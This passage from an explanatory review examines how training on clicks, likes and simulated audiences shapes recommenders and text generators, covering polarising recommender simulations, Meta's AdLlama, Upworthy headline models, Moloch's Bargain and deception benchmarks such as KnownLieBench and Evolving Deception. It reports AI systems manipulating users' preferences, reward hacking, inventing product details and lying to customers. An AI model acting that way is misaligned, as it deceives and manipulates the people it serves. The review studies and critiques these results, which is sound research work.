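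The simulated users make this outcome likely. They shift their tastes towards whatever is more convenient given what they expect to see, an assumption that Carroll and colleagues adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. The researchers also say they chose a setup in which a system trained by reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can find a manipulative strategy where one exists, but not how often one exists on real platforms.

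Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a political news recommender. It offered each user 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point for every click. There were five types of user. A "strong left" user, for instance, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other article. Whenever users saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to 75%.

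The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each choice. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, until halfway through the session, and left-wing articles after that. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whom it could not polarise, got what they already preferred. The same pattern appeared with types of user that were not in the training.

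This can increase total clicks. As a rough example, suppose seven right-wing articles are enough to raise a strong-left user's chance of clicking left-wing ones from 40% to 75%. The system loses about 2 clicks by showing them, because the user has a 10% chance of clicking each one instead of 40%. It then gains about 5 extra clicks from the next fifteen left-wing articles.

Yet a much simpler recommender earned a similar reward by picking articles at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with the most-clicked source. Repeated training runs still produced the polarising strategy. The comparison is imperfect because random picks include opposing articles, which polarise some users by accident.

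All of this assumes that opposing views polarise people. Kasirzadeh and Evans base that assumption on published research but call their version greatly simplified. Piccardi and colleagues report in their research review that field experiments that changed feeds, for example by showing people more content from the other party, have found both increases and decreases in polarisation. If opposing views made real users less polarised, this strategy would lose clicks and training would not favour it.

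On X, recommendations changed whom people followed, and those changes lasted, so a feed can reshape its own future audience. The simulations, unlike the X result, also show training favouring recommendations because they have this effect. To test this on a real platform, researchers would need to compare systems trained on short and long horizons and track the same users under each.

### When the item itself is generated

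A recommender can show only what somebody has posted. If no one has written that a vacuum cleaner doubles as an air purifier, a recommender can't show shoppers that claim. A generative model can produce the claim during training, and if it gets clicks, the model learns to make such claims more often. The model can also write a different version for each reader, while a recommender has to find an existing post that fits.

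Human posters also slow the process down. They have convictions and reputations, and each learns only from their own likes and the posts they happen to see. Training a language model pools every user's reactions, so the model becomes more likely to use a phrase with all later readers if it worked on some earlier ones. In the clickbait model, creators must put in effort to raise quality. A language model can write a useful product detail as easily as a misleading one, but the useful detail has to be true, so someone must supply facts that an invented detail doesn't need.

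In a feed of AI-generated videos, the generator learns from watch time only if the company trains it using watch time or a reward model that predicts watch time. If people just type prompts, upload the results and watch the view counts, the generator stays the same. The platform selects among videos, and users learn which prompts do well, as posters on Twitter learned which tweets do. Cliffhangers or shocking openings could become more common in either case, so viewers can't tell the two apart. Someone with access to the generator could, by comparing it with its baseline model.

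## What happens when a model learns ad copy and headlines from clicks?

AdLlama, Meta's click-trained model for Facebook ads, powers a tool called Text Generation. An advertiser types in an ad, and the model generates rewritten versions that the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. The advertiser can run up to five versions of the text at once, and Facebook's delivery system then shows the best-performing ones more often.

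### How AdLlama learned from clicks

Meta trained the model in two stages. In the first, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) learned to imitate rewritten ads. A larger Llama model wrote some of the rewrites, and human contractors wrote others. The resulting imitation model is AdLlama's baseline.

The second stage used clicks from Facebook advertisers' existing tests of several human-written texts for the same ad. Jiang and colleagues collected about 7 million pairs of these texts, each shown at least 2,000 times. The two ads in a pair had the same image, title and target audience, so only the wording could explain a real difference in click-through rate.

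The reward model gives each text a score r. The probability that text A gets a higher click-through rate than text B is then

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the actual winners as probable as possible. The researchers also tried a reward model that predicted each text's click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

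The reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time on pairs it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise in the clicks limits how high this score can go. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and Facebook shows each one 2,000 times, the better text will get more clicks only about 64% of the time. Even a perfect judge could not do much better than that on such pairs.

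For an advertiser's original text x and a rewritten version y, reinforcement learning then looked for the model with the highest average value of

r(x, y) − β × KL divergence − α × length(y),

where α is the price of each extra word or piece of a word. Training reliably raised the scores, but after a certain number of steps the text became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues think the model had begun to exploit flaws in the reward model. They chose a version from before this went too far, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small round of human ratings.

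### The ten-week test

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time (p = 0.0296). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Without adjusting for differences between advertisers, total clicks divided by total showings came to 3.44% for AdLlama and 3.04% for the imitation model.

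Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations (about 19.9 each instead of 16.8), but not more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked AdLlama's suggestions better. The additional variations could also explain some of the extra clicks, because the delivery system had more to choose from.

The test counted every ad, including those with text written by a person, that an advertiser made in those weeks to get an immediate response, such as a click or purchase. Only about 26% of the advertisers had created an ad with AI-written text in the months before the test. The 6.7% is therefore the effect of offering advertisers a different model, and the gain from the text AdLlama wrote may be larger.

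### What AdLlama shows about tactics

Jiang and colleagues do not report counting persuasion tactics or checking whether the ads were true, in either the main text or the appendix. Their experiment included the two models needed for such an audit, the imitation model and AdLlama, which differ only in the training on clicks.

Meta had also requested some tactics in the first stage, when its instructions for rewriting ads included "empathize", "pose as a question", "make actionable" and "focus selling point". If AdLlama often asks readers questions or urges them to act, it may have kept what it learned from the demonstrations. Only an increase in these tactics over the imitation model could count as unrequested.

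A more serious possibility is that the model learned to invent details. Jiang and colleagues note that the AI-written rewrites were more creative than the human ones but contained hallucinations more often. The imitation model therefore learned partly from ads with made-up details. If such details attracted clicks, only the general penalties for drift and length would have discouraged them in the second stage.

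Advertisers could stop some of these texts from running. A restaurant owner would probably notice a dish that isn't on the menu, but might happily accept exaggerated praise of the food. Jiang and colleagues suggest that future reward models could weight clicks by how likely advertisers are to select a text. The model would then learn to write texts that advertisers select and readers click. This would reduce false claims only if advertisers tend to reject them.

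AdLlama also picked up traits that nobody requested. With further training, its ads grew too long and became repetitive or irrelevant. Readers can spot these faults quickly, but they may miss a false claim about a product, because it can be short, relevant and well written.

Meta trained AdLlama in only one round, using the results of human-written ads. Jiang and colleagues propose feeding the results of AI-written ads back into training, which might let the model discover new formats. It could also learn tactics that human advertisers rarely used.

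### Which headlines win clicks

Headlines are easier to study because the American publisher Upworthy's experiments are public. According to Nieman Lab, its editors wrote 25 or more headlines for each story and aimed for a "curiosity gap", hinting at an emotional reward that readers could get only by clicking. Upworthy then showed different headlines to randomly chosen readers. The resulting archive covers 32,487 tests between January 2013 and April 2015, with 538 million showings and 8.2 million clicks, according to *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024).

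In one of these tests, the headline "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" had a click-through rate of 0.56%. A headline calling Yoko Ono "The Only Thing Standing Between New York And Catastrophic Gas Fracking" reached 1.24%. The first headline appeals to urgency, but readers clicked the second, which mentions a celebrity and a catastrophe, at more than twice the rate.

Across thousands of tests, Robertson and colleagues found in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023) that each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it. Clicks also reward some qualities that an editor would want anyway. ScienceBlog's *Simple headlines attract more online news readers* describes a study of more than 30,000 experiments at Upworthy and the *Washington Post*, in which readers tended to click on headlines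 with common words and readable writing.

Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, tested what a language model learns from this archive. They showed Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, pairs of headlines that Upworthy had tested on the same article, and asked which one it would click on. Its answers matched readers' choices in 53.7% of 2,892 pairs. Training on earlier Upworthy tests raised this to 85.8%, and the best version, which learned from the number of showings and clicks for each headline, reached 87.4%. These figures aren't comparable with the 57% for Meta's reward model, because Jung and An used only pairs with a statistically clear winner.

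They also checked which features the model relied on. The table shows correlations on a scale from −1 to 1, which are positive if headlines with the feature won more often and negative if they lost more often.

| Headline feature | Readers' clicks | Model's choices before training | Model's choices after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question mark | −0.174 | +0.075 | −0.165 |
| "I", "me" or "my" | +0.109 | +0.048 | +0.106 |
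| Contains a digit | +0.111 | +0.070 | +0.117 |
| More words | +0.118 | +0.151 | +0.160 |
| "You" or "your" | −0.010 | +0.018 | −0.017 |

The largest change was in how the model treated questions. Before training, it tended to choose headlines with question marks, although readers clicked on them less. After training, it avoided them almost as much as readers did. Questions are a familiar clickbait device, so learning from clicks does not always favour clickbait.

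Readers sometimes clicked more often on headlines that withheld information. The headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." had a click-through rate of 1.20%, compared with 0.27% for one that named Batman and ended with a question. The first headline leaves out the superhero's name, but the two also differ in other ways, and a single pair can't show which difference mattered.

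The trained model's choices also leaned towards longer headlines more strongly than readers' clicks did. If a company used it as a reward model to train a headline-writing model, that model would probably write headlines longer than readers want, much as AdLlama wrote ads that were too long.

Removing examples of a device from the training data may not make a model worse at ranking text that uses it. Jung and An removed every pair containing a question headline and retrained two other click predictors. The predictors' accuracy on question headlines hardly changed, apparently because they could rank these headlines using other cues.

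How much a model can learn also depends on the engagement signal. On a Chinese short-video service, a model trained on video captions correctly predicted which of two videos a user would watch for longer only 56.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A company that trained a caption-writing model on watch time would therefore give it little information about which captions work. A model trained to predict likes on short videos was correct for about 68% of 200 new videos when given the title and category, and about 78% when also given descriptions of the frames.

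These results also show a risk in using a simulated audience. An untrained Qwen3-8B playing the reader would reward question headlines, which real readers tend to avoid. More capable models have a weaker form of the same problem. Claude Opus 5.5 matched readers' choices in 72.1% of pairs and favoured headlines without question marks, but less than half as strongly as readers did. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) found in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* that unadjusted language-model answers recovered only 39% of a human effect measured in the Upworthy archive. A tactic that persuades simulated readers may therefore be much less effective on real ones.

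### Training a headline writer on the same tests

Jung and An's models only choose between headlines. K. Sudhir, a marketing professor at Yale, and colleagues used the Upworthy tests to train models to write headlines. They began with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. It makes the model more likely to write the winning headline in a test, relative to the losing one.

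*Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) reports that this training made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times more common. *From What Works to Why It Works*, a summary of what appears to be the same project, reports that the share of generated headlines with the word "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. The model also overused its five most common words and stopped using many rarer ones.

Direct preference optimisation aims at the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, so the formula for that optimum gives a rough estimate of how strongly training favoured "shocking". The odds of the word rose about 110-fold, which corresponds to a scoring advantage of 4.7β, where β is the weight on the drift penalty.

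When a model uses "shocking" in nearly half of its headlines, readers can no longer learn much from the word about which stories are shocking, even though it can describe a story accurately.

Nobody asked the model to use "shocking", but its training data did contain clickbait, because Upworthy's editors were trying to create curiosity gaps. If the model had only imitated the winning headlines, it would use the word about as often as they do. It used the word in more than four headlines out of ten, and human editors are unlikely to have used one adjective that often, so the training probably amplified the habit well beyond what the model copied. The increase from 0.7% also meets the second condition for an unrequested tactic.

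It is less clear whether "shocking" raises clicks. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) includes a machine-generated hypothesis that words such as "secret" and "shocking" help headlines win, but such a hypothesis needs testing. Even if "shocking" did help in Upworthy's tests, readers there were not seeing it in almost every second headline, and its effect could fade as it becomes common. The archive can't settle this because it ends in 2015 and contains no clicks on the newly generated headlines.

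Sudhir and colleagues call the result *reward hacking*, meaning that a model scores well by exploiting a weakness in the measure. Their remedy is to teach the model why headlines work. A language model proposes reasons why one headline beat another, and the researchers check these against more tests. They then use the reasons that hold up to train the model that writes headlines. *Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2025) describes these reasons as working like constraints from theory. The ARF, an advertising research organisation, says in its summary that the study used more than 23,000 tested headlines and that the method increased engagement while avoiding clickbait. Sudhir also reports that human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines and that the method did well with only a quarter of the tests.

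However, the validated reasons include curiosity gaps. A model trained with them may use fewer crude words like "shocking" and still withhold information to get a click. It would also be following a written instruction, so the tactic would no longer be unrequested. An advantage over ordinary training on clicks, which produces no list of reasons, is that an editor can read the list and remove any that seem unacceptable.

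### Asking for sensational headlines

An older experiment made sensationalism the stated goal. In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a scorer to tell sensational Chinese headlines from ordinary ones. The sensational examples came from Tencent News stories with many comments, and a summarising model wrote the ordinary ones. The scorer agreed with human judgments on 65% of test headlines. The researchers then used its score as the reward for training a headline-writing model.

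Training on reward alone produced nonsense. One headline about wearable devices ended, in translation, with "this message message pity introduction", yet received a sensationalism score of 0.99996 out of 1. Xu and colleagues therefore combined reward with imitation of human headlines. They weighted imitation by the training headline's sensationalism score, s, and reward by 1 − s, so the model learned more from imitation when the headline was sensational and more from reward when it was plain.

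Annotators rated headlines for 50 articles and called 60.8% of the new model's headlines sensational, compared with 42.6% of the summarising model's and 57.8% of the original human headlines. Fluency barely changed. The researchers read the outputs and found curiosity gaps, questions, prominent numbers, emotional words and direct appeals to the reader. For example, "Five characteristics of ladies shopping" became "5 warnings for ladies shopping: Have you been targeted?"

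Xu and colleagues asked for sensational headlines but did not list these five methods, so the model learned them in training. But the headlines it imitated already contained such methods, and the researchers did not count how often each appeared before and after training. The scorer had also learned to tell human headlines from machine summaries, so it may have rewarded questions because people write them more often than the summarising model did, rather than because they attract comments.

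### Suppressing clickbait

Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, tried to make headlines more engaging while limiting clickbait. They argue that engaging headlines and clickbait differ in degree. For example, a headline can leave out a detail to invite interest, or it can hide the main fact to force a click. They list ten such devices, each with an acceptable and an excessive form.

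The method uses no click data. A language model rewrote neutral Reuters headlines as clickbait, using up to three named tactics each time. The researchers trained one classifier to recognise clickbait and another to recognise the individual tactics. As the headline writer chooses each word, the system adds a bonus for the desired tactics and subtracts a penalty for clickbait:

log p(next word) + λ₁ × tactic score − λ₂ × clickbait score.

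Here p is the probability the language model gives to the word, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the bonus and the penalty. The clickbait classifier classified the synthetic headlines almost perfectly, but the researchers illustrate the final system with only five examples and report no human ratings or clicks.

Some of those examples cast doubt on the clickbait penalty. With it switched on, "Venezuelan crisis spawns boom in gambling" became "Venezuela's Desperate Struggle Highlights Troubled Citizens' Frenzied Quest for Luck". Another rewrite turned a report of a Pentagon contract into a question about the cost to taxpayers. A classifier that recognises one language model's version of clickbait can evidently miss other exaggerations and insinuations.

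Aperstein and colleagues conclude that clickbait is not an inevitable result of optimising for engagement. That may be true, but their experiment can't show it because no part of the system learned from engagement. Training the system to win clicks as well would be a harder test of the penalty, since it would favour any kind of clickbait that the classifier failed to recognise. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) addresses a related conflict by aligning news text with both objectives together.

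### Email, images and sales

Companies can use the same approach wherever they can count responses. Jiang and colleagues mention personalised emails, product descriptions and customer-service agents as possible uses. They also cite *Causal Alignment* (2024), in which Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra use A/B tests to improve language models for email marketing. These tests compare versions on randomly chosen groups. To increase user engagement, *Let AI Entertain You* (2023) uses rejection sampling, in which a system generates several candidates and discards the weaker ones.

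Jung and An point to two industrial systems that also optimise generated advertising images, using models of what people click. One of them adapts images to the preferences of different groups. Images need a different kind of audit because they can make a small product look large even when the wording is accurate, which a strategy audit of the text alone would miss. If each group sees different images, an audit also has to compare what the groups see.

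Training a sales agent on purchases takes far more data than training it on clicks. If one click in fifty leads to a purchase, detecting the same percentage improvement takes about fifty times as many showings. Refunds and complaints would be better evidence of whether buyers were misled, but they arrive later, and many disappointed customers never ask for their money back.

Sudhir suggests guiding sales and negotiation agents with written theory, and reports that such guidance brought chatbots based on weaker models up to the level of leading ones. As with headlines, any tactic named in the guidance would count as requested. Simulated sales make it easier to check agents for invented claims, because researchers know the facts about each product.

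## What happens when models compete for simulated buyers, voters and readers?

Sudhir's team and Meta both trained models on real clicks, but neither reported whether the trained models made more false claims than their baselines. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) made that comparison with simulated audiences. El and Zou trained two small open models to win over shoppers, voters and social media users, then used a judge model to check the texts for misconduct. They report in the abstract that "a 7.5% engagement boost comes with 188.6% more disinformation".

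*"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, traces El and Zou's title to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. Moloch was an ancient god said to demand child sacrifice, and Alexander used the name for competitions that push everyone into a race to the bottom. In El and Zou's version, a model wins more often but becomes less honest.

### How the contests worked

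The models were Qwen3-8B, which Jung and An also trained on headlines, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the sales task, a model turned an Amazon description of an electronic product into a one-paragraph pitch. In the election task, it turned a congressional candidate's biography into a short speech, and in the social media task, it turned a CNN or *Daily Mail* article into a post. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

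GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 characters, each with a short biography. They included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two texts about the same item, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the texts. The characters saw only those two texts, so they could not check claims against the original description or article.

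The instructions required both persuasion and accuracy. The sales model had to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description". The campaign model had to stay faithful to the biography, and the social media model had to seek the most likes while staying faithful to the facts. The instructions therefore prohibited invented details, but they neither requested nor prohibited charged political language.

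El and Zou used two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model writes two texts for each item, the audience votes, and the model learns to imitate the winner along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. The second method, *text feedback*, also trains the model to predict what all 20 characters thought of the two texts. The idea is that a comment such as "I like that it mentions the battery" carries more information than a vote. With both methods, the model went through the training items once.

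### What the judge counted as misconduct

GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, read each text and answered one yes-or-no question about it for each type of misconduct. The questions are narrower or stranger than the labels suggest.

"Disinformation" means that the text contains a number or quantitative claim that the source does not. This includes correct figures that the model remembered from elsewhere, but not invented quotations. "Populism" means charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". The social media task also had a question about encouraging unsafe or illegal acts.

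For "misrepresentation" in sales, the judge had to decide whether the pitch would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" unfair or deceptive commercial conduct. That wording, based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, suits a text that advises someone to cheat customers. It doesn't require the judge to check whether the pitch contains a claim missing from the product description.

In the main sales example, the product was a protective case for a Garmin Fenix 5X watch, and its description did not mention silicone. The baseline model's pitch left the material out. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch included "high-quality materials", a vague phrase that is hard to call false. After text feedback, it described a "soft and flexible silicone material". The model had no basis for that claim, and El and Zou regard it as clear misrepresentation that could break the law. Soft watch cases are often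 silicone, so the claim may have been true by luck. A count of invented product features before and after training would show whether training made the model invent them more often, but the judge's question does not provide that count.

The social media example is based on an article about a bombing of the Hazara Shiite community in Quetta, Pakistan. The baseline's post gave no casualty figures. The post written after rejection fine-tuning correctly gave the article's figures of at least 78 dead and 180 injured, while the one written after text feedback gave 80 dead. The attack appears to be the market bombing of February 2013, whose toll later rose to at least 91. The figure of 80 was therefore closer to the final number than the article's 78, but the model could not have learned this from the article.

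In the election example, the baseline model described a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while both trained models wrote text attacking "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Two separately trained models are unlikely to produce the same phrase by chance, so they may have copied it from the candidate's biography. If so, they were following the instruction to stay faithful to the biography.

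El and Zou checked the judge against human labels on 20 texts per question. Its labels matched theirs on 18 of the 20 for every question except unsafe encouragement, where it missed four of the ten cases that people had marked. But half of these texts were positive cases, whereas in the sales task the judge flagged only about 1% to 3% of pitches. If it wrongly flagged one honest pitch in 200, those errors could account for half of the baseline Qwen's flags, and the check included only ten honest pitches, far too few to rule that out.

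### Gains and harms

The table gives El and Zou's main results. The *excess win rate* is the percentage of contests a trained model wins against its own baseline, minus 50. The other rows show the percentage of texts the judge flagged, averaged over three rounds of judging.

| Measure | Qwen baseline | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama baseline | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
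|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: excess win rate | – | +0.08 | +0.52 | – | +6.26 | +5.93 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: excess win rate | – | +2.41 | +3.04 | – | +4.16 | +4.87 |
| Elections: unsourced numbers | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: excess win rate | – | +5.44 | +7.51 | – | +2.82 | +2.43 |
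| Social media: unsourced numbers | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The widely quoted 188.6% increase in disinformation is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's social media posts, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, though its posts still got more likes than the baseline's. Qwen's largest relative rise in sales misrepresentation, 57%, came with almost no gain in sales contests.

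The experiment measured only which of two texts the audience chose, although the abstract refers to sales, vote share and engagement. Llama's +6.26 means that simulated shoppers picked its pitch 56.26% of the time. Both pitches described the same product and every shopper had to choose one, so total sales could not rise. Voters also chose between two speeches for the same candidate, although they were told that two candidates were running.

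If a rival seller trained its model the same way, both would presumably win about half the contests again, and any extra false claims would remain. The paper's title refers to this trap. El and Zou did not test it, because each model trained for only one round, on contests between its own drafts.

The abstract also combines results from different models and methods:

| Abstract's pairing | Source of the gain | Source of the harm |
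|---|---|---|
| 6.3% more sales, 14.0% more deceptive marketing | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
| 4.9% more votes, 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populism | Llama, text feedback | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning |
| 7.5% more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more harmful encouragement | Qwen, text feedback | Qwen, text feedback |

Only the social media figures are paired correctly. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, not 14.0%. The one that gained 4.9 points in elections had 26.2% more unsourced numbers and 8.5% more populist language, so correcting the pairing raises one harm figure and lowers the other. El and Zou kept the original pairings in their abstract for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

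Another slip makes the harms look smaller. The main results table includes each untrained baseline in its averages as a change of zero, which gives an average rise in misrepresentation of 19.4%. The average across the four trained models is 29.1%, as the appendix correctly shows.

El and Zou also report a strong positive correlation between gains and harms in eight of ten cases. But each case compares only a baseline and two trained models, and three points often fall roughly on a line by chance. El and Zou describe a similar figure in the appendix as showing "cherry-picked cases".

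### Which increases could be chance?

The reported percentages match whole numbers of flagged texts out of 1,024. For instance, the three rounds of judging for Qwen's baseline sales pitches gave 1.07%, 0.68% and 0.98%, which are 11, 7 and 10 pitches. For text feedback, the table uses these counts to estimate how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the reported one if training had no effect. The estimates treat the texts as independent.

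| Change after text feedback | Flagged texts, before and after | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales misrepresentation | 9 → 13 | about 50% |
| Llama, sales misrepresentation | 23 → 27 | about 67% |
| Qwen, unsourced numbers in speeches | 58 → 74 | about 18% |
| Llama, unsourced numbers in speeches | 52 → 66 | about 22% |
| Qwen, populist language | 273 → 306 | about 12% |
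| Llama, populist language | 236 → 256 | about 33% |
| Qwen, unsafe encouragement | 16 → 19 | about 74% |
| Llama, unsafe encouragement | 10 → 14 | about 54% |
| Qwen, unsourced numbers in posts | 17 → 49 | about 0.01% |
| Llama, unsourced numbers in posts | 80 → 57 | about 5% |

Only the rise in unsourced numbers in Qwen's posts is clearly too large to be chance. Rejection fine-tuning also raised the number of posts with unsourced figures, from 17 to about 41, an increase that would happen by chance roughly once in 500 tries. The evidence on sales is much weaker, since four extra pitches in a thousand could easily be luck.

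The small rises carry some weight when taken together, because nine of the ten changes are increases. If each change were a coin toss, nine or more would be increases only about 1% of the time. But the measures are not fully independent, because two of them come from the same speeches. A text-by-text comparison might be more sensitive than these totals, because both models wrote about the same items and some candidates' biographies suit populist language whichever model writes the speech.

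El and Zou call their results robust and report standard deviations, but these come from running the judge, GPT-4o, three times. They measure only how consistently GPT-4o answers, and leave out variation in the texts a model writes and between training runs.

With 1,024 items, sampling error could also move a win rate by up to about 3 points either way. Llama's gains in sales and elections are larger than that, as are Qwen's on social media. Qwen's election gains are borderline, and its sales gains could easily be due to chance.

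### What Qwen may have learned

Even Qwen's clear increase does not show that the audience rewarded invented numbers. Picking the better of two drafts can at most double how often a rare feature appears, even if drafts with that feature always win. A model that imitated the winners perfectly would therefore go from 1.66% to about 3.3% at most. Qwen reached 3.97% with rejection fine-tuning and 4.79% with text feedback. Sampling error could explain the excess, but drafts with invented numbers would still have had to win nearly every contest to account for the rest of the increase.

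The Quetta posts suggest another possible explanation, which is that readers preferred posts with specific figures. The baseline gave no casualty figures, while both trained versions did, one of them correctly. A model that learned to cite more figures would also get more of them wrong, even if readers never favoured the wrong ones. The watch case fits this pattern, since the baseline left out the material and the trained models mentioned it.

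These two explanations call for different remedies. If readers reward specific facts, a developer could keep the figures and check each one against the article. If they reward exaggeration, accurate figures would lose to inflated ones, and checking them would reduce likes. Counting the correct and incorrect figures, and the votes for each, could distinguish the two explanations, but the judge flagged only unsourced figures. Training a copy of the model on randomly chosen drafts would show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning rather than the audience's choices.

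### A second simulated audience

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by randomly assigned age, sex, education, income and urban or rural residence. The trained models again beat their baselines in every task, and the average gain in sales roughly doubled.

The harms were less consistent. Populist language rose for both models under both methods. The largest rise was Qwen's, from 23.92% to 29.79% with rejection fine-tuning. Chance would produce a gap that large about 0.3% of the time, which makes this stronger evidence than the first audience provided. Llama's misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58% with text feedback, or from 25 pitches to about 37, but chance could explain that increase. Unsourced numbers in speeches did not change on average, though the trained speeches won by more than before. Unsafe encouragement fell in three of four cases.

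The study's strongest result appeared with only one of the two training methods. Unsourced numbers in Qwen's posts rose from 2.70% to 4.79% with text feedback but fell slightly, to 2.38%, with rejection fine-tuning. Of the ten combinations of model and measure, eight increased with text feedback and only five with rejection fine-tuning. El and Zou nevertheless describe a significant increase for most of the measures.

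This second experiment also gives a rough idea of the noise. The untrained Qwen model gets no audience feedback, so its rate of unsourced numbers should be about the same in both experiments. It rose from 1.66% in the first to 2.70% in the second, a 63% increase and a gap several times the reported standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.25 points. Most of the relative increases that El and Zou attribute to training are smaller than that.

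El and Zou also trained GPT-4o-mini itself through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. With the original audience, its excess win rate in sales was 8.08 points with rejection fine-tuning and 6.38 with text feedback. On social media, it did slightly worse than its baseline after training with text feedback. They give no misconduct rates for this model. OpenAI's system accepted the sales and social media tasks but rejected the election training as unsafe.

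### What real people preferred

GPT-4o-mini is a doubtful stand-in for human shoppers because unadjusted language-model answers reproduced human choices poorly in the Upworthy archive. El and Zou therefore asked people to compare 49 pairs of sales pitches, each with one pitch from a baseline model and one from a trained model. After excluding participants who failed attention checks, they had 925 choices from 38 people. These participants preferred the trained model's pitch 520 times, or 56.2%, close to the 56% that Llama reached with simulated shoppers.

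El and Zou calculate that a result this far from 50% would occur by chance less than once in 6,000 tries. The calculation treats all 925 choices as independent, but 19 people judged each pair and probably often agreed about which pitch was better. If answers about the same pair had a modest correlation of 0.1, the probability would be about 2%, and at 0.2 it would be about 8%. The trained pitches are probably more appealing, but 925 choices about only 49 pairs provide much less evidence than 925 independent choices would.

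The participants said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, but they did not buy anything. El and Zou did not ask them about speeches or posts and, more importantly, did not report whether people preferred the pitches with invented details. The test therefore confirms that training on a simulated audience can produce text that people like, but it does not show whether dishonesty contributed to that preference. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge.

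### Other markets and other agents

The closest independent training test gave a different result. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a set of 112 customer-service cases in which a company may gain by denying what a customer is owed. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about the customer's rights. If it answers correctly, a later denial can't be an innocent mistake. The model is then told that the company would benefit from refusing, but not told to lie.

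Across 18 models, about a quarter of the scored conversations contained a lie. Llama-3.1-8B lied in roughly half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never did. The researchers then trained a few open models on different rewards. Rewards that favoured the company did not raise the rate of lying by more than noise, and training towards honesty lowered it. Training graded on deception did not increase lying under the business incentive, but it made lies in the control conversations more successful. The training runs were small, so they could have missed a modest increase. They also rewarded refusals to customers, whereas El and Zou rewarded texts that an audience liked.

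Competition can also change a model's behaviour without any training. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the bids, and the auditor, who saw everything. After a session, a bidder could review it and rewrite its own instructions. When permitted to deceive, Qwen3-Max-Preview raised its win rate from 12% to 56% by revising its instructions, and its bids contained more false claims. Ying and colleagues report that bidders also became more deceptive when they reflected without any guidance about honesty.

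However, the six models often made false claims even before any rewriting. They made at least one in 84% to 94% of single-round sessions, though their instructions didn't mention deception. El and Zou's judge flagged at most about 4% of sales pitches, but the tasks differ and so do the measures. The auditor compared each bid with the bidder's true abilities, while El and Zou's judge answered a general legal question.

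In *Toolflation* (2026), seller agents wrote descriptions of real data-collection tools for AI buyers. The researchers asked the sellers only to compete, but every seller model came to claim more than the tools could do. The researchers had run the tools themselves, so they could compare each claim with what the tool delivered. The original vendors' descriptions had served buyers well, but one seller model exaggerated so much that buyers stopped relying on the descriptions and chose tools by their position in the list.

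## What happens when a model is rewarded only for changing someone's mind?

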